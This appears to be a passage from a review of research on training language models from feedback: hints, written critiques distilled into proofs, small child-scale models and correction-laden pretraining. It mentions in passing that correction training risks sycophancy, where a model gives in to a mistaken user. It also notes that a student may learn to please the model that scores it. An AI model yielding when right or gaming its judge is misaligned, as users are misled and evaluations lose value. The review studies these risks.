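The skill carried over to other subjects. With a teacher's hints, the trained model's score rose from 33.3% to 37.0% on programming problems, from 20.5% to 23.6% on abstract puzzles and from 42% to 56% on linguistic puzzles. Single-attempt training changed none of these by more than a point. On ten interactive tasks without a teacher, such as navigating a maze, the average rose from 46.9 to 51.7, but scores on code editing and a word game fell.

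These lesson scores count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so a model that merely varies its answers will gain from extra turns. The original Flash model often repeated itself, and some of the improvement may come from repeating itself less rather than from understanding the hints. Mismatched hints, like the mismatched comments in the code experiment, would help separate these two causes.

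In another experiment, the researchers also trained the student to predict the teacher's comments. The student could then criticise and correct its own work without seeing the solution, and it did better this way than with comments from the informed teacher. Learning to look for faults may therefore matter as much as the teacher's hints.

Training a model to accept corrections also risks teaching it to give in when it is right. The teacher responds only to wrong answers, so every objection in training is justified. The student is never trained to defend a right answer against a mistaken user, which is the situation the SycEval benchmark tests. Klissarov and colleagues say their method might encourage sycophancy and leave the question for further study.

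### A signal for every token

A reward for a whole lesson doesn't identify which words the model should change. *Distilling LLM Feedback for Lean Theorem Proving* (Narozniak, Biau and colleagues, May 2026) gets that information from written comments on the model's work. In its method, Feedback Distillation, a student model first attempts a formal proof. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6 in the main experiment, reads the attempt and the proof checker's output, then writes up to three instructions of the form "Do X" or "Don't do X".

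The researchers put these instructions in the prompt of a copy of the student. They run this copy over the student's original attempt and record the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens at each position. Training then moves the student, which doesn't see the instructions, towards those probabilities:

loss = sum over tokens of KL(copy with the comment ‖ student without it).

In one proof, the student wrote "π" where the copy that saw the comment gave 98% probability to "Real", the start of Lean's name for that number. If the student had given "Real" 5% and "π" the other 95%, that position would add 2.84 to the loss. Positions where the comment makes no difference add nothing. Unlike GRPO, this method can train the student on a problem even when every attempt fails.

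Narozniak and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 theorem statements and tested it on 256 new ones. After Feedback Distillation followed by GRPO, the model proved 75% on the first attempt, compared with 59% after GRPO alone, a difference of about 41 theorems. Feedback Distillation also kept the model's proofs more varied. At a stage where Feedback Distillation and GRPO had similar first-attempt accuracy, the model trained with comments solved more problems when given several attempts.

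Training was unstable, and the researchers acknowledge that the results don't match the best large-scale methods. They checked that changing the learning rate alone could not bring GRPO up to the higher score. The combined method also beat GRPO on another model, whose training was more stable.

People could not supply this many comments. The researchers used between 200 and 400 steps of Feedback Distillation before GRPO, with 128 attempts per step, which makes at least 25,600 comments. The annotators who corrected programs took 27 minutes per correction, and at that pace people would need about 11,500 hours to write 25,600 comments.

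### Teaching models that have read as little as a child

If teaching helps explain why children can learn from so little language, a small model should also learn faster with a teacher. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (Ma, Wang and Chai, 2024) tested this on word learning. A student model and a fully trained teacher of the same design each completed a sentence from its first five tokens. A third model estimated how much training a model usually needs before it writes such text. The student was trained on both completions, with higher rewards for text that was advanced for the student's stage of training.

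On the BabyLM corpus, the student took about 130 training steps to get halfway to its final performance on common words, compared with 870 with ordinary training. The advantage shrank to less than twofold when the researchers averaged over stricter standards. Practice without the teacher's demonstrations hardly helped.

*Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking reduction in pretraining data. A small GPT-2 model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time, in a faraway land". Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, scored them for readability, coherence and creativity, and reinforcement learning raised the scores. After 90 million words of pretraining and less than 1 million words of input during reinforcement learning, the small model's stories scored higher than those of a model pretrained on 500 million words.

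Comparing 1 million words with 410 million overstates how efficiently the student learned from feedback. The 500 million words came from repeated passes through a corpus of about 90 million, so the model had already seen most of the 410 million. The 1 million counts only the prompts, not the 20 million words the student wrote. The training took 20 hours on one graphics processor, while pretraining on 900 million words took less than 10. The same model supplied the rewards and judged the final stories, so the student may have learned to write what that model scores highly. Students pretrained on only 20 million words wrote longer stories, which earned a bonus, but otherwise barely improved.

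The interaction barely changed grammar, but for the student with the most pretraining, accuracy at keeping track of objects in a story rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. Mayer Martins and colleagues link this gain to the need to keep a plot coherent, but the test has given odd results in another study. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a model only slightly better than chance at grammar scored 40.9%, far above models with much better grammar.

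Conversation was harder to teach. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million words of talk between children and caregivers. It could tell a child's real reply from a random one 64.3% of the time. Training it with DPO to prefer real replies raised this to 68.4%, but DPO with replies written by Llama raised it only to 64.9%. Reinforcement learning with four rewards, including a language model's score for each reply, lowered it to between 60.6% and 63.7%. None of these methods noticeably improved grammar. The researchers describe the work as a pilot study and did not search extensively for the best training settings.

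Salhan and colleagues had Llama rewrite a student model's replies and trained the student to prefer the rewrites. In a small human evaluation, the dialogues of the two best students were grammatical and cohesive, but the judges found none of the four students' dialogues appropriate or coherent. A second teacher adjusted its language to different levels of difficulty. Training on easy language first produced almost exactly the same final scores as training on hard language first.

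In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (September 2026), Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi used recorded conversations to distinguish the ways caregivers respond. They trained a reward model for each kind of response to predict which utterances would elicit it. Requests for clarification counted against an utterance, and the other responses counted in its favour. They then used each reward to train small models that had learned from speech to children. The table shows the estimated percentage-point change in the probability that a model's sentence was grammatical.

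| Caregiver's response | After 1 million words of pretraining | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Asks for clarification ("huh?") | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledges the child ("okay") | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Responds with positive emotion | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Stays close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The effect of acknowledgements was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the result in the last row. Caregivers often rephrase a child's mistake while keeping its meaning, so a reward for closeness in meaning can reinforce the mistake the caregiver is correcting. The reward reduces the corrected sentence, which contains the information the child needs, to a number.

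None of these rewards reliably helped the models choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. An artificial reward that directly targeted grammatical errors did improve their scores on this test, so the training method could produce an improvement.

### What the teacher already knows

The teacher model that scored the storytelling student had itself learned from an enormous corpus. Any estimate of how much text it takes to produce a good storyteller from nothing has to include the teacher's text. But a comparison with children can reasonably count only what reaches the student, including the teacher's scores and demonstrations, because nobody adds a parent's reading to a child's word count.

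The teacher's knowledge may also explain much of the gain that Claude's comments produced on formal proofs. Claude was a much stronger model than the student, and its comments were about as good a preparation for GRPO as complete reference proofs. When a frozen copy of the student wrote the comments instead, the combined method still reached a higher peak than GRPO alone, though it did less well than a version that used the proof checker's raw messages. A model can therefore learn something from its own criticism.

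In the lessons by Klissarov and colleagues, the extra knowledge comes from reference solutions, so the method requires problems that someone has already solved, but not a stronger model. In the experiments with summaries and code, people supplied the knowledge. The source of the knowledge matters for correcting misconceptions because a teacher model may have the same misconceptions as its student.

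### Whether corrections spread and last

Correcting a model on some items improved its performance on others of the same kind. The programming model improved on tasks where nobody had corrected it, and the theorem prover improved on new statements. The evidence from the small models is weaker. Liu and colleagues caution that a model may produce more grammatical sentences without learning a rule that applies beyond the kinds of sentence it was rewarded for.

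Klissarov and colleagues' lessons permanently improve a model's ability to use hints, but the model keeps nothing from a user's hints once the conversation ends. The researchers call turning temporary adaptation into lasting knowledge an unsolved problem.

Imitation learning from comments and Feedback Distillation both change the model's parameters. To confirm this, Narozniak and colleagues used the same comment, such as "Be concise", throughout a training run. The student model's answers became shorter, and its probabilities converged on those of the copy that was given the comment. By the end, the student behaved as if the instruction were attached to every prompt.

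Keeping many different lessons is harder. If the copy that reads the comments never changed, it would give low probability to what the student had learned from earlier comments, and training would start to undo those lessons. The researchers therefore updated the copy gradually to follow the student. Faster updates sped up early learning but made training less stable.

The timing of corrections can matter too. People usually remove their mistakes before publishing, so ordinary text seldom shows an error followed by its correction. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained small models on artificial mathematics problems whose solutions included wrong steps, each corrected immediately. These models were more accurate than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. Even when about half the steps had an error inserted before them, the models seldom made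 such errors in their own solutions, which suggests that training on mistakes need not teach a model to make them, at least when a correction always follows.

Fine-tuning models on the same material after error-free pretraining did not significantly improve them when it changed only a small set of parameters. Enough fine-tuning of all the parameters did work, but Ye and colleagues compare this to continuing pretraining.

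None of these experiments tried to correct a popular misconception. Feedback Distillation could be used to try this, since it doesn't require a program to check the answer. An expert could explain why a broken mirror does not bring bad luck, and the student could learn from a copy of itself that had read the explanation. Researchers could then test whether the student answers correctly in a new conversation, when the question is worded differently and after further training on other subjects. They should also ask about real dangers, such as cuts from broken glass, in case the student has only learned to deny that broken mirrors do any harm.
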